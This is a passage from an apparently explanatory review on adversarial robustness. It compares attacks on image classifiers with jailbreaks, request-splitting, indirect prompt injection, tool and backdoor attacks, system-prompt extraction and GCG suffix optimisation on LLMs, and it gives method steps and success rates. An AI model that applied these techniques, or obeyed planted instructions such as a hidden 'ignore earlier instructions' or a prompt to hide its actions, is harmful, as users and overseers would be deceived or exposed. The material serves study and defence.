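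Language models are also difficult to attack, because an attacker cannot shift a word slightly in the direction of a gradient as they can a pixel. Rando and colleagues note that people still found worse failures than automated searches did. Some attackers also retrain the model itself, which would make no sense as an attack on a classifier, since anyone can retrain a classifier to give wrong answers.

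Rando and colleagues object that the judge used in an evaluation may be mistaken or may itself be open to attack. It is also hard to measure how much usefulness a model loses to a defence. A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, and no single accuracy figure captures how useful a general-purpose model remains. Companies often update their models without announcing it, so a second team may not be able to repeat the first team's test.

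The argument is strongest for jailbreaks. Rando and colleagues list the same difficulties for prompt injection, including defining success, but they also say the attacker's goal there is often clear. If the planted instruction was to send an email, a tester can check whether the email went out, without having to decide what counts as harmful. The range of possible inputs is still just as large as for jailbreaks.

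### A real problem instead of a toy one

Rando and colleagues discuss several replies to their own argument, including that the problems look harder because researchers have finally turned to the real ones. Gilmer and colleagues had complained that bounded attacks on images matched no actual threat, whereas people do jailbreak chatbots. Researchers could have invented an equivalent of ε for text, such as a limit on how many words the attacker may add, but most chose not to. This reply is a good defence of the choice of subject, but it does not answer the complaint about measurement, because a problem can be important and still too vaguely defined for anyone to tell whether a defence has improved.

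Others point out that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may generally be true, but they distinguish failing less often on average from being secure against the worst case, and they see hardly any progress on worst-case security. They are also wary of relying on layers of secret safeguards, which protect users but which outsiders cannot test properly.

### Whether "never output this" is simpler

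LLM developers arguably have an easier task than vision researchers, because they only have to make sure that certain outputs never appear. An image classifier must label guacamole as guacamole but never label a cat that way, so the same answer is right for one image and wrong for another.

Kim and colleagues tested a very simple rule of this kind, that a model must never output the word "purple". They trained three small LLMs to avoid the word, and all three did so on every ordinary test question, including questions about the colour of grapes. The researchers then used gradients to find strings of characters to add to the questions. With these strings added, the models avoided "purple" at most 3.5% of the time.

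A few lines of ordinary software can enforce the same rule perfectly by checking each answer for the word before the user sees it. This partly supports the reply, because "never output this" is easy to enforce if someone can say exactly what "this" is, but nobody can do that for harmful content. When Kim and colleagues used HarmBench's own judge as a filter, it rejected 64.3% of one model's answers to harmless reading-comprehension questions. Mazeika and colleagues mention the opposite error, in which the filter misses harmful content because a jailbroken model has encoded its answer.

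### Harmful requests in harmless parts

Even a perfect filter would not stop an attacker who splits a forbidden request into questions that are harmless by themselves and then combines the answers. In symbols, c(g(xᵢ), b) = 0 for every question xᵢ, but the attacker still obtains b. Brown and colleagues cite people who got remote jobs under false identities by asking LLMs for cover letters and answers to interview questions, which honest applicants also ask for.

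Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, therefore separate two kinds of attacker. A "security adversary" tries to force a forbidden output, and either succeeds or fails. An "inferential adversary" tries to learn something forbidden from permitted outputs, and can succeed by degrees. Glukhov and colleagues measure the leak by how much probability the attacker gives to the correct answer before the conversation (p₀) and after it (p₁):

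leak = p₁ · log(p₁ / p₀)

With natural logarithms, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 scores about 2. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold but scores only 0.02, because the attacker still has almost no idea of the answer. On questions about dangerous biology, splitting leaked about twice as much as an automated jailbreak method did. On chemistry questions, splitting had a clear advantage with one of the two attacking models, but its advantage with the other could have been chance. Glukhov and colleagues also prove that any defence that guarantees a limit on such leaks makes the model less useful to honest users, because they need the same facts as attackers.

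In a larger comparison, Brown and colleagues wrote 50 multiple-choice biology questions that well-guarded models refused and weak models got wrong. A small LLM without safeguards split each question, sent up to twelve requests to a strong model, and worked out an answer from the replies. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly for four of the seven strong models tested.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Best splitting method |
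|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |

A refusal counts as a wrong answer, which is why GPT-5's 1.3% is lower than blind guessing would score. Some of its 50.6% may be luck. Brown and colleagues conclude that splitting helps most against the safest models. GPT-5's results fit that conclusion well, but splitting did no better than the best jailbreak against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which refused nearly as often.

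Agents appear to have the same weakness. For *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) built 253 harmful office tasks, such as falsifying an audit log, and had an LLM divide each into about six steps. Leading agents refused most of the whole tasks but far fewer of the steps. Three safety classifiers, given the steps one at a time, labelled about 97% of them benign. Some steps were not harmless, however, because the LLM wrote the harmful instruction into a file during one step and told the agent in a later step to carry out whatever the file contained. That is closer to hiding a harmful request than to dividing it into harmless ones. The paper also cites a real case from November 2025, in which attackers divided an espionage campaign into subtasks for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

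The reply therefore fails for knowledge and for long tasks, though it may hold for outputs that are harmful in themselves, such as a slur. To catch a harmful request split into several questions, a defender has to judge a user's whole history. Brown and colleagues tried this with some success, but an attacker can spread the questions over several accounts or several companies' models.

### Restoring narrow objectives

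Rando and colleagues think it is worthwhile to show that a real system can be broken, even when "harm" remains vague. To make scientific progress, however, they want researchers to study small, formally defined problems, as they did with ε in computer vision. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that testers study one kind of harm at a time, starting with those that a program can detect, such as slurs. Testers could also compare attacks by how much each one raises the probability of a chosen response, which requires no judge. Alternatively, a company could train a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a particular hidden input, and invite researchers to extract the key.

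The hidden key would restore the check that researchers lost when they lost the bound. The company knows that at least one input works, so a search that finds nothing must have missed a working input.

It is less clear what success on such a problem would prove for LLMs than for images, where robustness within ε is at least necessary for security against anyone who can alter the file. The proposals for LLMs define the forbidden output narrowly and do not restrict the input. A model that reveals a key might still withhold instructions for a weapon, particularly if a separate filter checks for them. The "purple" experiment gives good reason to doubt a training method that cannot enforce even a simple rule, but it does not prove that the method fails on every other rule.

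Schwinn and colleagues discuss what narrow objectives would leave out. Commercial systems include filters and monitoring for suspicious users, and an attacker may get in through a part that the simplified problem omits. Vision researchers saw this happen when classifiers that resisted bounded changes failed on altered colours or simulated weather. A slur detector would also miss a harmful request split into harmless parts. Some of the most useful discoveries came from people experimenting with real models, who found a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed: most leading models would answer a harmful request if the user put it in the past tense.

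## The new ways in: conversations, outside text, tools, images and training data

An attacker can reach an image classifier mainly through the picture it has to label or its training data. Besides the user's question, a commercial LLM may read the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, retrieved documents and web pages, uploaded pictures, and the results of any tools it has used. Different people control these inputs, and some of them may want to harm the user.

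### The user's own prompt

A user attempting a jailbreak controls only what they type. If the jailbreak works, the model's training to refuse has failed. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides handwritten jailbreaks into two groups.

Some attacks exploit a conflict between an LLM's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse harmful requests. The attacker adds instructions that the model cannot follow while refusing, such as to begin its answer by agreeing, to avoid the usual wording of a refusal, or to play a character who would answer.

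Other attacks exploit a gap in the safety training, which covers a narrower range of text than the rest of the training. A model may be able to read a request in Morse code, a rare language or base64 (a way of encoding data as ordinary letters and digits) without having learned to refuse it in that form. A weaker model that cannot decode base64 is immune to that version, so Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to find out what a model can do before choosing attacks. Refusals can also extend to languages the safety training did not cover. Microsoft gave its Phi-3.5 models safety training only in English, but its red team found that the refusals carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch.

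A user can also spread a jailbreak over a whole conversation. In the Crescendo attack, the user starts with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden request one step at a time. The LLM's input includes the conversation so far, so its earlier answers influence the next one. A request that it would have refused at the start can then look like a natural next step. Unlike splitting a request into harmless parts, Crescendo ends with an answer that the model should have refused to give.

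Attackers may send an image classifier thousands of queries too and learn from the results, but an ordinary classifier labels each image independently of the earlier ones. Earlier messages in a conversation with an LLM, however, change how it responds to later ones.

Some users get harmful answers without trying. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe long test conversations in which the tester played someone who had lost a loved one or talked about harming themselves. They think harmful content is probably worse when a user comes across it by accident than when an attacker extracts it on purpose.

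### Instructions planted in outside text

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker could plant instructions in a web page or an email for someone else's LLM to read, which they named indirect prompt injection. Until early 2023, researchers had generally assumed that attackers would type directly into the LLM. With indirect prompt injection, the attacker needs no access to the assistant, and the victim is usually its user.

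The attack works because instructions and data reach an LLM through the same channel. When a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, the program around the model joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the page into one input. It may put markers between them, but the markers are part of the same input, and the model does not reliably treat them as boundaries. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to the flaw behind SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, but an LLM has no separate channel for data. Greshake and colleagues therefore compare an LLM that reads untrusted text to a computer that runs untrusted code.

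Attackers can publish the text on a web page and push the page up the search rankings, put it in a code repository that a programming assistant will read, or email it to the victim. They can also trick someone into copying it from a website and pasting it into a chatbot. The victim may not notice the attack. For example, Bing Chat could read whatever page was open in the user's browser, and Greshake and colleagues found that it followed instructions on the page that the user could not see.

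Greshake and colleagues adapted their list of dangers from conventional computer security. A compromised assistant could send private data to the attacker, recommend a phishing site or give a false summary of a document. If it can both read and send email, the attacker can use the planted text to make it send copies of that text to other people, whose assistants then do the same, so the text spreads like a computer worm. If it keeps notes between conversations, the attacker can have it save the planted text there, so that the attack resumes later. An attacker may also want to make the assistant useless, for example by having it replace letters with lookalike characters so that its searches fail.

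The attacker may not have to plan the details of an attack. In some tests, the model searched for evidence to support a false claim the researchers had planted, although the user's follow-up questions may have prompted those searches. The researchers demonstrated their attacks on Bing Chat, code-completion tools and applications they had built with GPT-4. These demonstrations showed that the attacks were possible but did not establish how often they would succeed.

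Bullwinkel and colleagues describe every attack or failure in terms of the same few parts. Their example of a scammer who emails someone with an LLM assistant breaks down like this:

| Part | In the email example |
|---|---|
| System | An assistant that summarises a user's emails |
| Actor | A scammer, who can send the user an email |
| Technique | A hidden instruction in the email, telling the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and show a malicious link |
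| Weakness | LLMs often fail to distinguish the system's instructions from the user's data |
| Impact | If the user clicks, stolen data or malicious software on their computer |

Listing the weakness and the impact separately is useful because one can change without the other. If Microsoft let this assistant send emails, the weakness would stay the same but the possible impact would grow. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise red teams to start from the impact by asking what harm the system could do where people will use it, then work backwards to the attacks that might cause that harm.

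The closest equivalent in computer vision is a stop sign that someone has altered with stickers. The attacker has no access to the car's software, and the people in and around the car are at risk. But stickers can only make a classifier choose a different label from its list, while a planted instruction can give an LLM a new task.

### Tools that turn a bad output into an action

In the email example, the user still has to click on the link, but an attack on an agent may not need the user to do anything. When an agent uses a tool, the LLM writes a command, a program runs it, and the result becomes part of the LLM's next input. An attacker who plants text in that input may be able to choose the next command, which runs with the agent's permissions. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) lists this as a separate technique, partly because agents can often use tools that an attacker could not reach directly.

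Microsoft's red team used an agent-like system in this way in an exercise that took three steps:

1. They wrote prompts in a language that is rare in training data, and got the system to reveal the names of internal functions.
2. They planted an instruction that made the model write a script calling those functions.
3. They ran the script, which extracted users' private data.

The tools themselves may be malicious. Developers often connect tools to agents through servers that follow a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Thousands of these servers are publicly available. An agent reads a tool's description to learn how to use it, so whoever writes the description can plant instructions there. MITRE cites a case where attackers used one of these servers to steal private data. In February, MITRE (2026) also mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that completes tasks without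 continuous human oversight, to find the techniques attackers depend on most.

Other attacks on these products do not involve the LLM. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested an AI application that processed videos with an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. An attacker could have uploaded a specially made file to make the server send requests to internal systems that outsiders could not reach. The same file would also have worked if the application had passed its videos to a simple image classifier.

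Classifiers can also trigger actions, such as unlocking a door or stopping a car. Their developers decide beforehand which action each label triggers, so an attacker can only choose among those actions. An agent writes its own commands, so an attacker who controls it may be able to specify which file to send, to whom, and with what message.

### How often planted instructions work

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked agents built on 13 models. The agents used tools such as email, wrote code, or operated a computer through its screen. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to look for urgent messages. The attacker controlled part of a marketing email and had to make the assistant mark a notice about a contract deadline as read. In nearly every scenario, the agent's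 final reply also had to hide what had happened, since few users read the full record of an agent's actions.

Of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. The organisers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models, including models the attacks had not been written for. They also added two models, including Gemini 3 Pro. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against four of the models.

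| Model | Attempts in the competition | Rerun of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning | 4.8% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 16% |

All of these models date from 2025, so the figures show how much models can differ but not how vulnerable the newest agents are. Gemini 3 Pro resisted far more of the attacks than its predecessor. More capable models were not reliably safer. Across the 13 models, attack success rates correlated only weakly with scores on a hard science test, and the correlation could have been due to chance.

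The 0.5% rate counts beginners' attempts and every failed draft. Participants still found a working attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. When the organisers took attacks that had beaten Claude and GPT models and repeated them on the same models, at least half worked again. An attacker with a working text can therefore expect it to succeed much more than 0.5% of the time, and can send it to many people.

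However, participants had advantages that a real attacker would often lack. They saw the conversation before their planted text and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. This is reasonable given what the participants knew, but more skilled or persistent attackers could do better than the average participant.

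Attacks that worked on the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.5, were the most likely to work on other models. These 44 attacks succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others, while none of the attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus. One participant's template worked, with small changes, in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training the model is not enough, so developers also need to restrict what agents can do.

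### Pictures that contain instructions

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text, so it has the same entry point as an image classifier. Microsoft's red team tested one by asking for content that would help with illegal activities. The model usually refused typed requests but often complied when the testers overlaid the text of the request on an image. Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute this failure to insufficient safety training, though they give no success rates. The model had probably learned to refuse mainly from typed examples. If so, attackers exploit the same kind of gap when they write requests in base64 or a rare language.

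The attack is almost the reverse of an adversarial example, which makes a classifier mislabel an image, for example by labeling a panda as a gibbon. The vision-language model had to read the picture correctly to follow the words in it, and the testers had no reason to make those words small or faint. They did not need gradients, though researchers have used them to make images that jailbreak such models.

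Outsiders can plant instructions in images too. Greshake and colleagues built an early example in 2023. The risk is greater for agents that operate a computer, because they see web pages as screenshots, and anyone who can buy an advertisement can put text in those screenshots. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, 16.2% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded when it operated a computer, compared with 8.9% when it used tools through text. Across all the models, however, attacks on computer use succeeded less often than attacks on tool use (3.1% compared with 4.8%). The scenarios were different, so we can't tell from these results whether it is easier to attack through images or text.

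### Leaked training data and system prompts

A user may want to extract information from an LLM instead of making it misbehave. The information may be in the training data, in documents the application has retrieved, or in the system prompt, which is the developer's written instructions at the start of the model's input.

According to Vassilev and colleagues, Nicholas Carlini and others gave the first practical demonstration that language models can leak their training data. They inserted made-up, easily recognised text into the training data and measured how readily the trained model reproduced it. Researchers later extracted real training data from GPT-2 by having it continue many different openings and using a statistical test to pick out the continuations it had probably memorised. Larger models tend to memorise more, and attackers who already know part of a text can extract more of it.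 Researchers gave a model a single sentence of a New York Times article, fed its output back to it, and recovered further passages.

System prompts can be easier to obtain. Researchers extracted more than 60% of the prompts in some combinations of model and dataset by asking a small set of fixed questions. A company may regard its prompt as a trade secret, and the prompt may also contain security rules. Users can sometimes extract retrieved documents in the same way, by asking the model to repeat them. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that an LLM will reveal any private information in its input if the input also contains untrusted text. Under that assumption, the email assistant could reveal the user's other emails as well as show the scammer's link.

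Classifiers leak information too. An attacker may be able to use a classifier's answers to work out whether a particular record was in its training data, reconstruct some of that data, or copy the model. But the attacker has to infer this from labels and scores, whereas an LLM can print a memorised phone number in full. A classifier also has no written instructions for an attacker to steal.

### Poisoned training data and backdoors

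Poisoning is older than any of these attacks. The attacker changes the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. Vassilev and colleagues trace the first examples to security software, with attacks on a system for recognising computer worms in 2006 and on spam filters in 2008.

A backdoor is a form of poisoning that researchers first developed for images. The attacker adds a small pattern, such as a coloured square, to some of the training images and gives them the same wrong label. The classifier learns to associate the pattern with that label. It works normally on images without the pattern, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor. The attacker can later add the pattern to any image to get that label.

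In an LLM, the trigger can be a word or phrase, and it can cause more than a wrong label. Researchers have made triggers that act as a universal jailbreak, so the model answers any harmful request containing the chosen word. They have also made models give bad summaries of any text that mentions a particular phrase. A red team that does not know the trigger is very unlikely to type it by chance.

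LLM developers are more exposed to poisoning because they need so much data. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights should be trained on about 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers can only get that much text by collecting it from all over the internet. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their contents before the next developer downloads them. The publisher can guard against this by including a cryptographic fingerprint of each page, which lets developers check whether the page has changed, but this does not help if the page was malicious from the start.

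Many companies build on a model that someone else trained, and the supplier may have put a backdoor in it. Researchers have found that some backdoors survive further training by the buyer, even training meant to make the model safer. In July 2026 MITRE added to its catalogue a related attack that doesn't change the weights. Some model files also contain the template that arranges instructions and messages into the model's input. An attacker can insert hidden instructions into the template and share the file, and someone who checks only the weights won't find them.

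### Removing refusals by fine-tuning

Some developers publish their models' weights, and others let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data. Either practice lets an attacker change the model itself. An LLM acquires most of its knowledge in the first and largest stage of training, and learns to refuse harmful requests mostly in later stages. The later training makes the model less likely to use some of this knowledge but does not necessarily erase it. An attacker can therefore remove the refusals with a little more training while preserving the knowledge.

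MITRE counts this as a form of jailbreak, along with editing the weights directly and deleting separate safety filters. Attackers may not have to do this themselves, because people share models without refusals in public collections. Fine-tuning can also make leaks worse. Researchers have used it to extract personal information that a model memorised in its first stage of training.

Attackers have a reason to retrain an LLM that they don't have with a classifier, because they want the LLM to work well without its developer's restrictions. If a red team tests only whether a model with public weights refuses harmful requests, it is testing a safeguard that any competent attacker can remove by retraining the model.

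### Fitting both kinds of system into one catalogue

NIST and MITRE both had catalogues of attacks on machine learning that they needed to extend to LLMs. In NIST's catalogue, Vassilev and colleagues keep two lists, one for "predictive" AI, which includes classifiers, and one for "generative" AI. Both lists sort attacks by the attacker's goal, using three goals from conventional security: stopping the system from working, making it give wrong results, and extracting private information. The generative AI list adds a fourth goal, misuse. It covers jailbreaks, which don't fit the other three because a jailbroken model may be working perfectly for its user and violating only the restrictions set by its owner.

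They also describe what the attacker controls. The list for generative AI includes "resource control", the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will read.

MITRE instead keeps a single catalogue, ATLAS, and tags techniques that target AI as predictive, generative, agentic or some combination. The table compares the two schemes.

| Attack | What the attacker controls (NIST) | Kind of AI (ATLAS) |
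|---|---|---|
| Altering an image to change its label | The input to be classified | Predictive |
| Jailbreaking with a prompt | Their own queries | Generative, agentic |
| Planting instructions in outside text | Resources the model reads | Generative, agentic |
| Misusing an agent's tools | Their own queries, or resources | Agentic |
| Extracting a system prompt | Their own queries | Generative, agentic |
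| Poisoning training data | Training data | All three |
| Removing refusals by fine-tuning | The model | Generative, agentic |

ATLAS has grown quickly to cover LLMs and agents. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a project with companies including Microsoft and JPMorganChase helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. MITRE now updates the catalogue every month.

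Some of MITRE's tags are too narrow. It marks "Craft Adversarial Data" and "Insert Backdoor Trigger" as predictive only, but an image optimised to jailbreak a vision-language model fits the first technique's description well, and the trigger for an LLM's backdoor can be a typed word. A red team that planned its tests from only the techniques tagged as generative would miss both.

The two catalogues also use "prompt injection" more broadly than many researchers do, applying it to some attacks by users as well as to instructions planted by outsiders, which they call "indirect" prompt injection. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who follow ATLAS, therefore classify the text laid over an image as prompt injection, although the attacker was the user. When a company reports how many prompt injections its red team found, the number is unclear unless the company also says whether the user was the attacker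 or, as in most indirect attacks, the victim.

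## Finding attacks with gradients, and why this works less well on text

Gradient attacks on images shift every pixel slightly. This is impossible with text because an LLM reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 32,000, and an attacker can only replace one token with another. Researchers have found ways to use gradients on text, but the resulting attacks are slower and much less reliable than those on images.

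### Early attacks on text

Inside a language model, each token is represented by a list of numbers called its embedding. The loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers, and Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used it to choose replacement words. If the current token has embedding e and a candidate has embedding e′, the predicted change in the loss is

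(e′ − e) · ∇ₑL

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, the current token is at (0, 0) and the gradient is (−1, 0.5). Swapping in a token at (2, 1) should change the loss by −1.5, and swapping in one at (−1, 0) should change it by +1. Here the loss measures how far the model is from the answer the attacker wants, so the attacker prefers the token at (2, 1). Computing this prediction for the whole vocabulary takes less time than running the model once.

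Wallace and colleagues looked for "universal triggers", short sequences that cause a chosen error on any input they are attached to. Three words placed in front of film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Other models predicted whether one sentence follows from another. When it did, their accuracy was about 90%, but adding any one of five words reduced it to less than 2%. The words worked just as well on a model not used in the search.

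*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) uses the same kind of search to find out what language models have learned, rather than to attack them. At each step, it picks one position in the prompt, uses the gradient to shortlist tokens for that position, runs the model with each one and keeps the best.

By 2023 developers were training chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and the existing text attacks mostly failed against them. To find out whether the chatbots were robust or the attacks were weak, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tried the attacks on problems known to have solutions. They used brute force to find inputs that made GPT-2 produce a rare word, then checked whether two published attacks could find any input that did the same. The better attack solved 11.1% of the problems, and only 30.6% when it could use ten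 times as many tokens. Its failure against a chatbot was therefore little evidence that the chatbot was robust. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search method would succeed, and one appeared the following month.

### The greedy coordinate gradient method

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a new search method for jailbreaks, called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). The attacker leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix, usually 20 tokens long, which GCG optimises.

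The program needs a loss, but "harmful" has no formula, and a harmful request has many possible answers. Zou and colleagues therefore chose a proxy goal, which is that the model's answer should begin with a phrase that agrees to the request and repeats it. A model that has begun this way usually carries on. The phrase has to repeat the request because otherwise the search could succeed with a suffix that changes the subject, for example by asking for a joke. If the phrase consists of tokens t₁ to t_H, the loss is

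L = −log p(t₁, …, t_H | request + suffix)

The probability p is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each given the ones before it. Suppose the phrase has five tokens. If the model gives the first a probability of 0.001 and each of the others 0.9, the loss is about 7.3. If a suffix raises the first probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.5.

The search works as follows:

1. Start with a suffix of 20 filler tokens.
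2. Compute the gradient at every position, and for each position shortlist the 256 tokens with the largest predicted drop in the loss.
3. Make 512 copies of the suffix. In each copy, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 512 copies, compute the actual loss for each, and keep the copy with the lowest loss.
5. Repeat from step 2, usually 500 times.

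Each step has 640,000 possible single swaps (20 positions × 32,000 tokens). The shortlists reduce these to 5,120, and the program tests 512 of them. To find one suffix that works for many requests, the program adds up the losses for up to 25 requests, bringing in a new request only when the suffix works on the earlier ones.

The main difference between GCG and AutoPrompt is that GCG considers all positions at each step instead of one. Zou and colleagues compared the two with the same number of trials per step on two open models of about 7 billion weights. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

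| Goal | Model | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the model print an exact harmful text | Vicuna | 25 | 88 |
| | Llama 2 Chat | 3 | 57 |
| Break one request with its own suffix | Vicuna | 95 | 99 |
| | Llama 2 Chat | 45 | 56 |
| Break new requests with one shared suffix | Vicuna | 98 | 98 |
| | Llama 2 Chat | 35 | 84 |

Vicuna was so easy to jailbreak that AutoPrompt would have been enough. The change from AutoPrompt mattered for making a model output an exact text and for jailbreaking Llama 2 Chat, which had stronger safety training.

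Some suffixes are much more universal than others, meaning that they work on many more requests. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, traced this to how strongly a suffix dominates the information that reaches the last few tokens before the model's answer. They used this finding to make GCG suffixes up to five times as universal in some cases, without extra computation. They also used it to build a defence that at least halved the attack's success rate with little loss of usefulness.

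### The cost of a search

Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can form 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, suffixes. GCG usually runs for 500 steps and tries 512 suffixes at each, so it evaluates 256,000 suffixes and computes 500 gradients. A PGD run on an image typically takes tens of steps, with one gradient computation each. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre chip, to produce one GCG suffix for a model with 7 billion weights. Each evaluation also takes more compute because LLMs are much larger than most image classifiers.

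A large number of possibilities does not by itself make a search hard. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, as Schwinn and colleagues point out, but there are far more possible images. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, calculate that there are about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ possible colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, compared with 10¹²⁸ possible texts of 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Even if the attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8/255, about 10¹⁸⁵⁰⁰⁰ images remain.

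Having many pixels to change helps the attacker, because small changes add up. A PGD step adjusts every pixel value at once, and the gradient predicts the effect of such small changes fairly well. The prediction can be less accurate for a GCG step, which replaces a single token, because the new token's embedding may be far from the old one's.

### Where the search goes wrong

The gradient describes how the loss changes close to the current embedding. In the two-number example, the predicted change of −1.5 would be accurate if the loss followed a straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1). In a deep network, the loss may fall at first and then rise, and an attacker who has to jump to another token's embedding can't stop where the loss is lowest. This is why GCG runs the model on every candidate instead of relying on the prediction.

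The gradient's prediction may contribute very little. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used GCG to plant instructions in emails, files and other text that an agent would read. On agents built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, GCG succeeded up to 24.1% of the time, compared with 45.2% for a method in which another LLM writes and revises the text. They then replaced GCG's shortlists with tokens chosen at random. On two of the four groups of tasks, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%. Most of GCG's success on this model must therefore have come from testing hundreds of swaps and keeping the best. Rando and colleagues likewise describe searches of this kind as close to random.

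One small model is not enough to show that gradients never help. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) call gradient attacks on LLMs "still unreliable" and generally recommend other methods, but their gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time against one published defence.

A search can also succeed where it previously failed if it starts from a better point. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) tests a Llama 3 model that developers had trained to resist prompt injection. Standard GCG never found a universal suffix that worked, even with extra computation. A version called Checkpoint-GCG attacks saved copies of the model from successive stages of the defensive training, starting each search from the previous result. Its suffixes worked on the first attempt 75.3% of the time. As with the GPT-2 problems, the ordinary search had missed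 solutions that existed.

The proxy goal can also mislead, because a model may begin with the chosen words and then fail to do what the attacker wants. When Carlini and colleagues got Vicuna to swear at the user, it then wrote that it was joking and had to be polite. For agents, Hofer and colleagues aimed for a sentence stating that the agent would carry out the planted instruction, because aiming for the exact command worked less well. But the attack succeeds only if the agent then issues the command.

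Optimising the proxy for longer can make an attack worse. Zou and colleagues tracked their suffixes' success rate on models that they had not used in the search. It rose during the first half of the run, then began to fall because the suffixes had become too specific to the original models, where the loss was still decreasing slightly.

Attackers on text face another problem with no close equivalent in digital images. The program optimises tokens, but the attacker sends ordinary characters, which the target's software may divide into different tokens. A suffix can therefore stop working even though its characters are the same. Hofer and colleagues had to discard every candidate whose tokens changed when converted to text and back.

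The results also look odd, because GCG usually produces a jumble of unrelated words, word fragments and punctuation. A defender can use a language model to measure how improbable a text is (its perplexity) and reject anything that scores too high. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple checks can easily detect the triggers from earlier work, such as those of Wallace and colleagues. Image attackers who stay within a small ε don't have this problem.

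Attackers can sometimes evade filters by searching only for natural-looking text. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports triggers that fooled classifiers and looked natural to people. Fooling those classifiers was easier than jailbreaking a modern chatbot, and requiring natural text rules out most of the suffixes that GCG could use.

### Suffixes on models with closed weights

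An attacker who cannot see a commercial LLM's weights can try a transfer attack, which uses a suffix optimised on open models. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of small open models, and tested the suffixes on commercial models with 388 new requests. The table gives the percentage of requests that each commercial model answered.

| Model | Request alone | One suffix | Best of several suffixes |
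|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

In the last column, a request counts as broken if any of the suffixes worked. PaLM 2's figures are also higher because the researchers checked eight answers to each prompt and counted it as a success if any one of them was. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that still failed on GPT-3.5, and got nearly all of them answered.

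These results made GCG famous because they suggested that anyone with an open model could break closed ones. But Zou and colleagues cautioned that suffixes made on Vicuna may have worked so well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. If so, the commercial targets were less independent of the open models than they appeared.

Suffixes transferred much less in later tests. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tried suffixes on 13 open models and found inconsistent transfer. Models trained only on examples of good answers were easy to break, even if they refused harmful requests under normal conditions, whereas models trained on comparisons between better and worse answers were extremely hard to break, even when the search used their own gradients.

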